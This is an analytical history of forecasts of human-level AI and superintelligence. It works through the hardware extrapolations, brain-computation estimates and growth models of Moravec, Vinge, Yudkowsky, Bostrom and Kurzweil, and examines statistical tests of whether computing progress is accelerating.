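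Moravec replied that hardly anyone used supercomputers for AI. Most were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and all the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious one. Some laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, but the processors communicated too slowly for most AI work. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, which two of the workstations already on researchers' desks could have matched.

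Moravec calculated that firing people and giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have given those who remained a hundred times as much computing each, equal to about seven years of growth at one doubling a year. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that those who remained would still have had ten times as much computing each, and asked whether Moravec therefore endorsed the plan.

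Moravec conceded that in extreme cases something other than computing would hold researchers back. A few days later he sent a simple model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer that runs at 100 MIPS in year 1. Computing power is proportional to spending, its price halves every year, and full AI takes 100 million MIPS. The last column below, which multiplies researchers by years, is not in his model.

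| Researchers | Computer budget for each, per year | Full AI in year | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 140 |

The starting gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, so a thousand researchers with ordinary machines finish in year 20. Ten researchers with a hundred times the power each finish about six years sooner. Moravec redistributed only the money for computers. If the salaries of the 990 dismissed researchers also went to hardware, the remaining ten would have twice that power and could finish another year earlier.

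Moravec based all the dates on the hardware. In each case he assumed that the researchers would have the software ready when the machine was fast enough, even though the last group does so with a 140th of the labour. He did not believe this himself, because he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error, and that discoveries depend partly on luck and so require many attempts. That is a sensible objection to mass firings, but it makes the number of researchers a second limit on progress, and he gave no way of comparing its effect with that of computing power.

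Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, economists' term for a formula that relates output to inputs. The output would be successful trials per year, and the inputs the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. With that formula and the total number of trials needed to develop AI, anyone could work out the best research plan.

Moravec's claim that computing power sets the pace of AI depends on how much a researcher's output rises with machine speed, as two hypothetical formulas show. Suppose first that the number of successful trials is proportional to both the number of researchers and the speed of each one's machine. With a fixed computer budget, ten researchers can have machines a hundred times as fast as a thousand researchers can, so both groups get the same amount done. Now suppose that the number of trials grows only with the square root of speed. Each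 of the ten then gets ten times as much done as each of the thousand, so together they manage a tenth as much. Moravec's claim needs something close to the first formula, and he had no data to choose between them.

Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop work at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec offered only one number that might be used in such a calculation, his estimate that evolution took at most 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, to produce human intelligence. He also thought engineers had already reproduced much of that progress. This is a reason to think that trial and error can eventually succeed, but it doesn't indicate how many more trials engineers need.

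David Villa, another commenter, asked why someone shouldn't immediately spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI, if only to prove that it could be done. The largest machines of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed it would pay off. He preferred to wait, because the computing power one can buy grows exponentially over time but only in proportion to spending.

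### Knowledge as the bottleneck

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had all improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought slow machines limited progress there. They had chosen problems where they believed the limit was how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge they still had to encode. If they were right, Moravec had picked the fields where his claim was most likely to hold.

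Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most intelligence is unconscious and takes trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson pointed out that a faster computer does not collect that knowledge by itself, and asked whether Moravec's claim about the pace of AI might fail for that reason. Moravec didn't answer directly, but he agreed that bigger AI systems would take far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for this work.

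Włodzisław Duch, who joined the discussion a few weeks after Hanson, offered the Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. This Japanese programme of the 1980s to build computers for AI had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but in Duch's view the project achieved little. He considered speed necessary but doubted that it would solve the classic problems of AI, such as representing complex knowledge or giving a program common sense. Programmers knew how to use more speed in chess, but the right structure was much harder to find for Go, and harder still for everyday thinking.

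Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, even though a human brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's. He estimated that the gap between AI computers and the brain was far larger, at a hundred million-fold. He also pointed to the robots around him, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but by then were driving across the country.

The comparison with the mouse supports the view that a small machine can't be enough, which Duch had already granted, but gives no reason to think that a large one is. By Moravec's own 1976 figures, elephants have brains about six times the size of a human's and killer whales seven times, yet he acknowledged that no other species had developed a culture comparable to ours. The reply also makes his claim hard to test. If the Fifth Generation doesn't count because its machines were too small, then any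 success supports his claim but no failure before the crossing date can count against it.

### McCarthy's opposite view

McCarthy thought that computers were already powerful enough. Moravec recalled him joking that human-level AI would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy still held this view in 2007, when he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. Those computers ran at about 1 MIPS, so his and Moravec's estimates of the computing power needed differed by a factor of a hundred million. On McCarthy's view, a crossing date has no bearing on when AI arrives. He wrote that most researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict the date.

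He was less absolute about hardware than this suggests. In 1976 he had accepted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power, though he thought the ideas of the time might fail even with a thousand times more than that. His position is as hard to refute as Moravec's, since nobody can rule out an undiscovered program that would run on an old machine.

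Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, accepted that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, and a program must weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to make sense of even a small part of it. This is a strong point about real-time vision, but it does not answer McCarthy's 1976 challenge to produce a program that understood a single picture after running for two days.

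Moravec also makes a more careful claim in the essay, that computing and ideas can partly replace each other. Copying every neuron would take more computing than his 100 million MIPS but less invention, because engineers could follow a wiring diagram and good models of neurons. Programs that reproduce human thought more abstractly might run on existing computers, but finding them could take geniuses lifetimes or be beyond human ability, and Moravec admitted that nobody knew.

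If computing and ideas trade off this way, nothing special happens at 100 million MIPS. Good enough ideas could bring human-level AI before the crossing date, and a shortage of them could delay it until computers were powerful enough to copy the brain cell by cell.

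## From a date for hardware to a date for superintelligence, 1993 to 2000

Moravec's charts ended at machines that could match people. In the 1990s, other writers used the date when his hardware curve reached human level to estimate when machines far more capable than any person would appear. They reasoned that if computers could one day do everything a human mind does, they could also design better computers, which could design better ones still. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, had described this process in 1965 and named it an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first machine capable of starting it before the end of the century.

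### Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He prepared the paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He acknowledged Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world.

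Vinge wrote that he based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that become intelligent as a whole, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that the first three depend in large part on better hardware. In a revised text, he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

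He reported how widely experts disagreed, but made no calculation of his own. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, a gap that would close in 15 years if computing power doubled every 18 months. The majority agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years, between 2002 and 2032. A few suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

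Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence is almost the same as the majority's range for hardware parity, which leaves hardly any time to develop the software. Yet he expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and thought that self-aware machines would probably arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If "substantially" means a hundred times, the extra 6.6 doublings would take another ten years at 18 months each, moving the majority's range to 2012 to 2042.

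Vinge also thought that if the pessimists were right, the Singularity might never come. He believed that engineers could keep up the hardware trend only by automating more and more of the design work. If machines proved unable to take over that work, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Moravec's chart, by contrast, simply extends the trend until it meets the brain estimate. On that approach, raising the estimate by a factor of ten billion, or 33 doublings, would only delay the date to around 2042.

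### Yudkowsky's four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Staring into the Singularity* that the curve might bend upward if machines took over the design work. He announced the essay in November 1996 to the Extropians, an email list for enthusiasts of radical future technology (Yudkowsky 1996). He wanted to convince readers that beings smarter than humans were utterly incomprehensible, and he urged them to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He later rejected the kind of dates he gave in the essay.

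His starting point was that computing speed doubles every two years. Since researchers do the work behind each doubling, he restated the rule as one doubling for every two years of research. When AIs are the researchers, those become subjective years, which measure how much thinking the AIs get done. An AI that runs twice as fast as a person does two years of thinking in one calendar year. So the first doubling after AIs match people takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Call the total S:

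S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …

Halving every term gives S/2 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from S leaves S/2 = 2, so S = 4. After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years have passed, and speed exceeds every finite limit before the four years end.

In this calculation, the AIs wait for each full doubling before they move to faster machines. If they adopt each small gain as soon as it arrives, their speed grows at a rate proportional to its square and becomes infinite sooner, after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

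The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published the underlying argument in 1985. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considered it the most compelling reason to expect a singularity. He observed that, by this reasoning, Moore's law implies its own breakdown through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

The four years begin when AIs match human researchers, so Yudkowsky also needed a date for that. *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, a 2005 blog post, quotes his estimate from the essay. He combined then-current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and got 2021. That puts the end of the series in 2025.

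Yudkowsky assumed that only thinking speed limits research. Hanson (1996) objected on the email list that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Chip designers also have to test prototypes and wait for factories, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait. Hutter pointed out that physical machines in factories would have to make the new computers. The twentieth doubling in the series would take two minutes, in which the AIs would have to design the next computers, build them and move onto them.

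If manufacturing adds a fixed three months to every doubling, there is no longer any date at which speed becomes infinite. The thinking time still sums to four years, but twenty doublings also need five years of manufacturing, and a hundred need 25. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time taken by each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. But the delay leaves most of the acceleration in place. In this example computers become a million times faster in nine years, which would take 40 years at a steady two years per doubling.

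The series also assumes constant difficulty, with each doubling taking as much thought as the last. Engineers may find that later doublings take more, because they made the easy improvements first. If the work grows by a factor of d with each doubling, the total is:

2 / (1 − d/2) years, for d less than 2

With d = 1 this gives Yudkowsky's four years, and with d = 1.5 it gives eight. At d = 2 the extra work cancels the extra speed, and each doubling still takes two calendar years, as if people were still doing the research. Nobody in 1996 had measured d. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) reports that Moravec built a similar model in 1999 but called the assumptions that lead to infinity too optimistic.

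Leitl (1996), a member of the list, rejected even the two-year doubling. He replied that computers were already in a "saturation zone" because data transfer between memory and processor was hardly getting faster. He expected a jump when machines with many processors became common, then a halt when chip-making reached its limits. The weakness he identified in fast processors was real, but Moravec's figures for the mid-1990s show personal computers improving faster than before.

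### Bostrom's two brain estimates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the hardware arithmetic more fully than Vinge or Yudkowsky. Bostrom (1998) presented a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which he wrote in 1997 and revised the following year. By superintelligence he meant an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every area, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skill. He later explained that he had presented only the case in favour, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%.

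He gave the brain two estimates. For the upper one he counted the signals that pass between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

He stated the result as 10^17 operations per second, dropping a factor of 2.5 and counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

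Bostrom's lower estimate was Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, or 1,000 per neuron, compared with a million per neuron in his upper estimate. Moravec had seen reasons why an estimate based on the retina might be too high or too low. Bostrom thought 10^14 was, if anything, too high. He expected the cortex to contain at least as much redundancy as the retina, because evolution has probably optimised a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought.

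The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. The table compares the dates calculated from that starting speed with the dates Bostrom published.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
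| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | – |

Three of his four dates are a year or two late. The later pair fits the unrounded upper estimate, so he may have rounded that estimate only when he wrote it down. Counting in whole doublings would explain all four dates. Six doublings bring the supercomputer to 9.6 × 10^13, just short of the lower estimate, and a seventh ends in December 2004 at the faster rate or mid-2008 at the slower. The unrounded upper estimate takes eighteen doublings, which end in December 2015 or December 2024. These discrepancies matter much less than the thousandfold gap between the two brain estimates, which moves the date by ten years at the faster rate and fifteen at the slower.

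Bostrom and Moravec both used 10^14 operations per second, but Bostrom's lower dates are much earlier because he estimated when the world's most powerful computer would reach that speed, while Moravec considered a $1,000 machine. The American government had just ordered a computer that would run at 3 × 10^12 operations per second, for $94 million. For the same computing power to cost $1,000, the power available per dollar would have to double 16.5 times, which takes about 25 years at 18 months per doubling. Because other users would get the most powerful machines first, Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to the same power. Adding ten years to his latest date gives 2034, just outside the first third of the century.

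Bostrom himself noticed another problem with the earlier dates. As Moravec had conceded, 10^14 operations per second are enough only for efficient software that does not simulate each cell. Engineers might learn to write such software only after they had simulated an entire brain neuron by neuron. In that case, the first human-level AI would need computing power near the upper estimate, and the lower estimate would apply only to its successors.

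### Fifteen years for chips and fifteen for neuroscience

Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit around 2007, but thought manufacturers would get past it, as they had when they moved from relays to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. They could draw finer circuits with x-rays or electron beams, stack chips in layers, or connect many processors. He also warned that progress could slow when the industry's spending levelled off, since a chip factory could already cost over $2 billion and research spending was $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

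He wrote that speeds might well keep doubling after 2012, but that nobody could use Moore's law to argue that they would. Both dates for his upper estimate fall after 2012, so by his own standard the trend supports only the dates for his lower estimate, which require the more advanced software.

For the software, Bostrom proposed copying the brain's way of learning. He argued that engineers could do this without understanding the adult brain in detail, because the cortex seems to start out as a flexible, general-purpose mechanism. In one experiment, researchers replaced the normal input to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains with input from the eyes, and the area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom inferred that the brain may need only two or three learning rules and that experience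 supplies most of the rest.

He supposed that neuroscientists might know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012, and called this "a wild guess". In support, he noted that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years before and that better instruments were on the way. This is evidence that a young field was growing quickly, but it doesn't show how much remained to be discovered. His plan for human-level AI required both the hardware and the neuroscience, so even with careful arithmetic about supercomputers, the final date was no more certain than his guess about neuroscience.

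The ferret experiment suggests that a learning machine might need little structure at the start, but it does not reveal the learning rules. Bostrom was doubtful about backpropagation, which trains an artificial neural network by working backwards from its errors. He wrote that it was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Deep learning researchers later made progress by using it to train vastly larger networks, without waiting for neuroscientists to work out how the brain learns.

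Large-brained whales and dolphins were a difficult case for him, as they were for Moravec, because they lack human-level language and abstract understanding. He replied that what they lack could be very simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. Even if he was right, something simple can still be hard to find, and more hardware would not reveal it.

Bostrom also adopted Moravec's explanation of AI's disappointing record. He thought human-like performance needed at least 10^14 operations per second, far more than the computers of the 1970s could provide. He concluded that the early projects could not have succeeded and that their failure was no argument against later ones. This follows only if no program, however well designed, could manage with less computing power. McCarthy would have rejected that premise, because he thought the computers of the 1970s were fast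 enough.

### Faster minds and better ones

Bostrom expected superintelligence to come soon after human-level AI. The AIs would help build better AIs, investors would provide more money, and one AI could acquire another's skills by copying them instead of repeating the training. The hardware trend alone gave him another reason, because an AI moved to a computer twice as fast would think twice as fast, even if nobody improved its program. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) calculated that if computer speed doubled every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within 14 years of reaching human level, since seven doublings multiply speed by 128. In Yudkowsky's series, the same seven doublings take just under four years, because each gain in speed also shortens the research that leads to the next.

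Bostrom called a mind like this, with human abilities but much greater speed, weakly superintelligent. Vinge had made the same distinction in 1993 and doubted that speed alone was enough. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. This objection is weaker for a mind that starts at human level, because a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster does a century of thinking in a year and might use it to find a better design.

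The hardware chart doesn't show how hard that design work is, so it can be used to estimate when faster minds will arrive, but not when minds that are better in the sense of Bostrom's definition will. In the 2000 article, he acknowledged that AI research might reach diminishing returns once researchers had picked "the low-hanging fruits", and he saw no clear way to predict whether it would. The unknown factor d in Yudkowsky's series reflects the same uncertainty.

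### Early checks on the hardware

In a postscript of October 1998, Bostrom reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered an $85 million computer from IBM for 2000 that would run at 10^13 operations per second. He judged this to be in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. The machine would be 6.7 times as fast as the 1997 record holder, a gain of 2.7 doublings in about two and a half to three years. That fits his doubling time of 12 months. Doubling every 18 months would have produced only a three- or fourfold gain.

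By his second postscript, in August 2000, Bostrom thought hardware was improving somewhat faster than expected. IBM expected Blue Gene, a supercomputer it was developing to study how proteins fold, to run at over 10^15 operations per second around 2005. Most of the gain would come from using many processors at once, as Leitl had anticipated, rather than from making each one much faster. Bostrom therefore proposed reading Moore's law as describing how much computing power a fixed sum buys. To guess the date of superintelligence, he suggested using $100 million, a hundred thousand times the sum Moravec used.

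The new crossing date in his 2000 article depends on this plan. He wrote that supercomputers would reach the upper brain estimate of 10^17 before 2019, using what he called a conservative doubling time of two years. Starting from the planned 10^15 in 2005, the hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years, and ends in 2018. But the fastest computer in 2000 ran at 10^13, and doubling that every two years does not reach 10^17 until about 2027. The earlier date requires IBM to raise the record a hundredfold by 2005, a doubling every nine months, with the two-year doubling starting only after that. In October 2005 the fastest Blue Gene ran at 2.6 × 10^14, about a quarter of the planned speed.

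Both postscripts are almost entirely about computer hardware. Bostrom wrote in 2000 that software progress was harder to quantify, and he offered no measure of whether neuroscientists were on course for 2012.

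## Kurzweil's accelerating curve and the objections to it, 1999 to 2011

Bostrom would not extend Moore's law beyond about fifteen years, because nobody could be sure what would follow silicon chips. Kurzweil thought the history of computing gave reason not to worry about this. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that chips were only the latest of several technologies to make computing cheaper, and that the pace had quickened throughout the twentieth century. He attributed this to a general law of accelerating returns, which he also applied to biological evolution. These claims went well beyond Moravec's and gave critics more to attack.

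### Five technologies on one curve

Kurzweil's chart begins with the data-processing equipment of the 1890 American census, followed by machines built from relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and finally chips. The change from tubes to transistors was his model for the other transitions. In Kurzweil's (2007) account, engineers shrank vacuum tubes year after year until they could make them no smaller. Tubes stopped improving, but transistors work differently, and computing power per dollar kept growing. He expected chips to reach a limit too, and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

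Kurzweil estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. He explained the yearly doubling by noting that every two years manufacturers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip and the transistors ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled. The gain in speed largely ended around 2004. Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, also thought that progress seemed to be accelerating. In *What Next?*, written in 1999, he observed that the industry had kept up exponential growth for a hundred years by inventing its way around each barrier.

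### The growth model

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, offers a reason for the shape of the curve. V stands for computing power per unit of cost, which is the height on the chart. W stands for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The first assumption is that computing power per unit of cost is proportional to knowledge:

V = c1 × W

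The second is that computers help people learn, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c2 × V

Here t is time, and c1 and c2 are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2 × W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, so with W0 as the knowledge at the start:

W = W0 × e^(c1c2t)

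V grows at the same steady rate, so at this stage the model has no upward bend.

The bend comes from one more assumption. Kurzweil added N, the resources people devote to computing, and assumed that it also grows exponentially:

N = c3 × e^(c4t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, the total computing power those resources can buy:

dW/dt = c2 × N × V = c1c2c3 × e^(c4t) × W

Without N, knowledge grows by a fixed percentage each year. With it, the percentage itself rises exponentially. The solution is an exponential inside another exponential:

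W = W0 × exp[(c1c2c3/c4) × (e^(c4t) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, and it lasts only as long as N keeps growing. If spending on computing levels off, the percentage stops rising and the line continues straight at the slope it has reached.

Kurzweil considered the first assumption conservative, because inventions often multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm that each double a computer's speed together make it four times as fast. But if the feedback is stronger, with knowledge growing in proportion to W², for example, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, as computing speed does in Yudkowsky's series. Kurzweil rejected that result because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data looked to him like a double exponential. In effect, he chose the equations to match the curve.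 The model shows that plausible causes could produce a double exponential, but it adds no evidence that they did, since nobody had measured W.

The appendix also gives a formula fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve starts at 10^−5 calculations per second in 1900, or one every 28 hours, and reaches about 2.5 × 10^9 in 2000. It implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, which is roughly the sequence Kurzweil described.

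In the model, the growth rate rises as fast as N does. In the formula, it rises 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2% a year, so for the model to fit the formula, N must also have grown by 1.2% a year. Kurzweil put the resources for computing at about $1 trillion a year in 2005. At 1.2% annual growth, they would have been about $280 billion in 1900, when computing meant mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Real spending must have grown many times faster, and in the model that would have bent the curve far more sharply than the data do. The formula may describe the data well, but growth in spending doesn't explain them, at least in Kurzweil's simple model.

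### Brain estimates and dates

Kurzweil first estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplied a hundred trillion connections between neurons, all working at once, by 200 calculations per second each. He therefore expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain around 2019, but by 2001 he had moved the date to about 2023. *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change* (Perspectives on Business Innovation, 2003) summarised his 1999 book as forecasting that computers would have more computing power than the brain by 2020.

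In 2005 Kurzweil halved his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^16 calculations per second and kept the date. The change amounts to one doubling, which takes less than a year at that point on his curve. The new figure came from working copies of brain regions, the approach Moravec had taken with the retina. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil wrote that four methods gave estimates between 10^14 and 10^16, and that he had used the top of the range to be conservative. His formula reaches 10^14 in about 2017, so the range covers six years.

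His figure for copying the brain cell by cell was much higher:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations per signal = 10^19 calculations per second

The table compares dates from Kurzweil's formula with dates from steady doubling. The steady-doubling projections start in 2005 at 5 × 10^10 calculations per second per $1,000, which is the formula's value for that year.

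| Target for $1,000 (calculations per second) | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16, one brain | 2023 | 2023 | 2040 |
| 10^19, one brain copied cell by cell | 2032 | 2033 | 2060 |
| 10^26, ten billion brains | 2049 | 2056 | 2107 |

Kurzweil could have arrived at 2023 without a double exponential. In 2005 he believed that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, and continued doubling at that rate would have given the same date. Further acceleration matters for the later targets and brings the last one forward by seven years.

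Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, six years after the hardware would become affordable, and what he called the singularity in 2045. His singularity is less absolute than Vinge's. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, and said that no quantity in his forecast becomes infinite. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, the first chapter of the 2005 book, describes growth rates that are finite but so extreme that they "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". A limit of this kind has no exact date. He expected machine intelligence to be billions of times more powerful than human intelligence before the middle of the century, and his formula gives a figure of that size. In 2049, $1,000 buys the equivalent of ten billion brains, so $1 trillion buys a billion times that capacity. In 2045, $1 trillion buys only about 24 million times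 that capacity, so the formula does not single out 2045.

### Software from brain scans

Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, so he also made a forecast for software, which he expected researchers to derive from the brain. Scanners would show living brains in ever finer detail, neuroscientists would write a mathematical model of each region, and engineers would combine the models on sufficiently fast computers. In an essay he reissued in *celebrating* (2020), he wrote that researchers already had detailed models of several dozen regions, with results that closely matched those of the regions themselves. He also pointed to implants that restore some hearing to deaf people and treat Parkinson's disease. He thought it conservative to expect a complete map of the brain, with a working model of every region, within 30 years. By 2006 he expected researchers to understand how the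 brain's several hundred regions work within about twenty years.

Kurzweil recalled a debate with a neuroscientist who had spent 18 months modelling a single ion channel, a tiny gate through which charged particles enter and leave a neuron. The neuroscientist multiplied that effort by the number of similar parts and concluded that a model of the brain would take a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that this assumed computers and scanners would be no better in fifty years. He was right, but to replace a hundred years with twenty or thirty, he needed to know how fast researchers' understanding was growing and how much of the brain they still had to understand. He had a century of prices and a target for hardware, but nothing comparable for understanding. Better scanners let researchers see more of the brain, but they could see a region in detail without knowing what it computes. Paul Allen, a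 co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar objection in 2011.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. The genome contains that design, and he calculated that it holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression to remove repetition. The genome's size limits how much information the initial design can contain, but it does not show how long people will take to work the design out. A short set of instructions can be very hard to understand, and these instructions produce an adult mind only after years of growth and learning.

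Kurzweil acknowledged that brain scanning had contributed little to AI until recently. He used it as an existence proof, meaning that at least one route to the software would be open within a couple of decades, and did not claim it was the only one. If AI researchers found another route first, his predicted date could still be right even though neuroscience had lagged.

### Does the curve really bend upward?

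Yee's check on the 1999 data was informal. A curve that can bend will always fit at least as well as a straight line, so showing that the bend is real requires finding that it improves the fit by more than chance would.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, ran that test on other data. They used a database that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had assembled on storing information, sending it and calculating with it. For each of these three tasks they analysed performance and performance per dollar, giving six series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They also allowed for correlation between neighbouring points. Machines from the same few years share technology, so if one lies above the trend, the next one probably does too. Ignoring this would make the evidence for a bend look stronger than it is.

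Their first test fitted a family of curves whose shape depends on one number, λ. The curve is an ordinary exponential when λ is zero, and its doubling time shrinks over time when λ is negative. The best-fitting λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin for all six series, so they rejected steady exponential growth.

They then compared other curves, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers.

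| Curve | Doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | rejected for all six series |
| Two exponentials joined at a break | changes once | better score than the hyperbola on five of six |
| Hyperbola | shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at a fixed date | better score than the double exponential on four of six |
| Double exponential | shrinks by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero | a close third |

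The three remaining curves scored too similarly to rank. Kurzweil was therefore right that progress had sped up, but the data did not show that it was still speeding up. A single change of pace would also explain the data, and the economist William Nordhaus had found one around the Second World War in his own figures for computer speeds. Nagy and colleagues did not treat their break dates as technological revolutions. They distrusted the two-part curve for forecasting, because anyone who allows one unexplained change of pace has to allow for another in the future. They also warned that a good fit to past data is a weak guide to prediction, and did not rule out that the double exponential would predict best.

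The crossing date depends heavily on the choice of curve. Kurzweil's formula rises by a factor of 10^14.4 over the twentieth century, an average doubling time of 2.1 years. A single straight line with that slope, passing through the formula's value for 2000, would reach 10^16 in about 2046. A bend in the curve, whether from a double exponential or a single break, justifies using the faster recent rate, which brings the forecast forward by about 23 years. But the test does not show that the recent rate will last.

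Some later writers have returned to the simpler curve. In *moores law over 125 years* (2023), the investor Steve Jurvetson, who has kept a version of Kurzweil's chart up to date, describes the long-run trend as a pure exponential. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also treats long-run improvement as exponential with some noise, and cites a large body of research in support. A modest bend is easy to miss on a chart that covers twenty powers of ten, and it depends heavily on the earliest machines, whose speeds are hardest to compare.

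Kurzweil also chose which machines to plot, and his 49 are a small sample of those built in a century. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists the histories and databases he used for the 2005 chart but gives no rule for picking machines from them. An author who expects a smooth curve can leave out an overpriced machine that falls below it without meaning to mislead anyone. Nagy and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only machines that beat everything before them. That rule guarantees that the trend will rise, but not that it will bend upward. The bend still appeared in storage and communications as well as calculation, so Kurzweil's choice of machines is unlikely to have created it.

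### The milestone chart

When Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked points to fit a line, he was defending a different chart from the 2005 book, Countdown to Singularity, which covers billions of years and doesn't show computing prices. Each point is a milestone in biological or technological evolution, such as the first life, the Cambrian explosion (when the main animal body plans appeared), writing or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and Kurzweil took this to show that technology had continued an acceleration that began with life.

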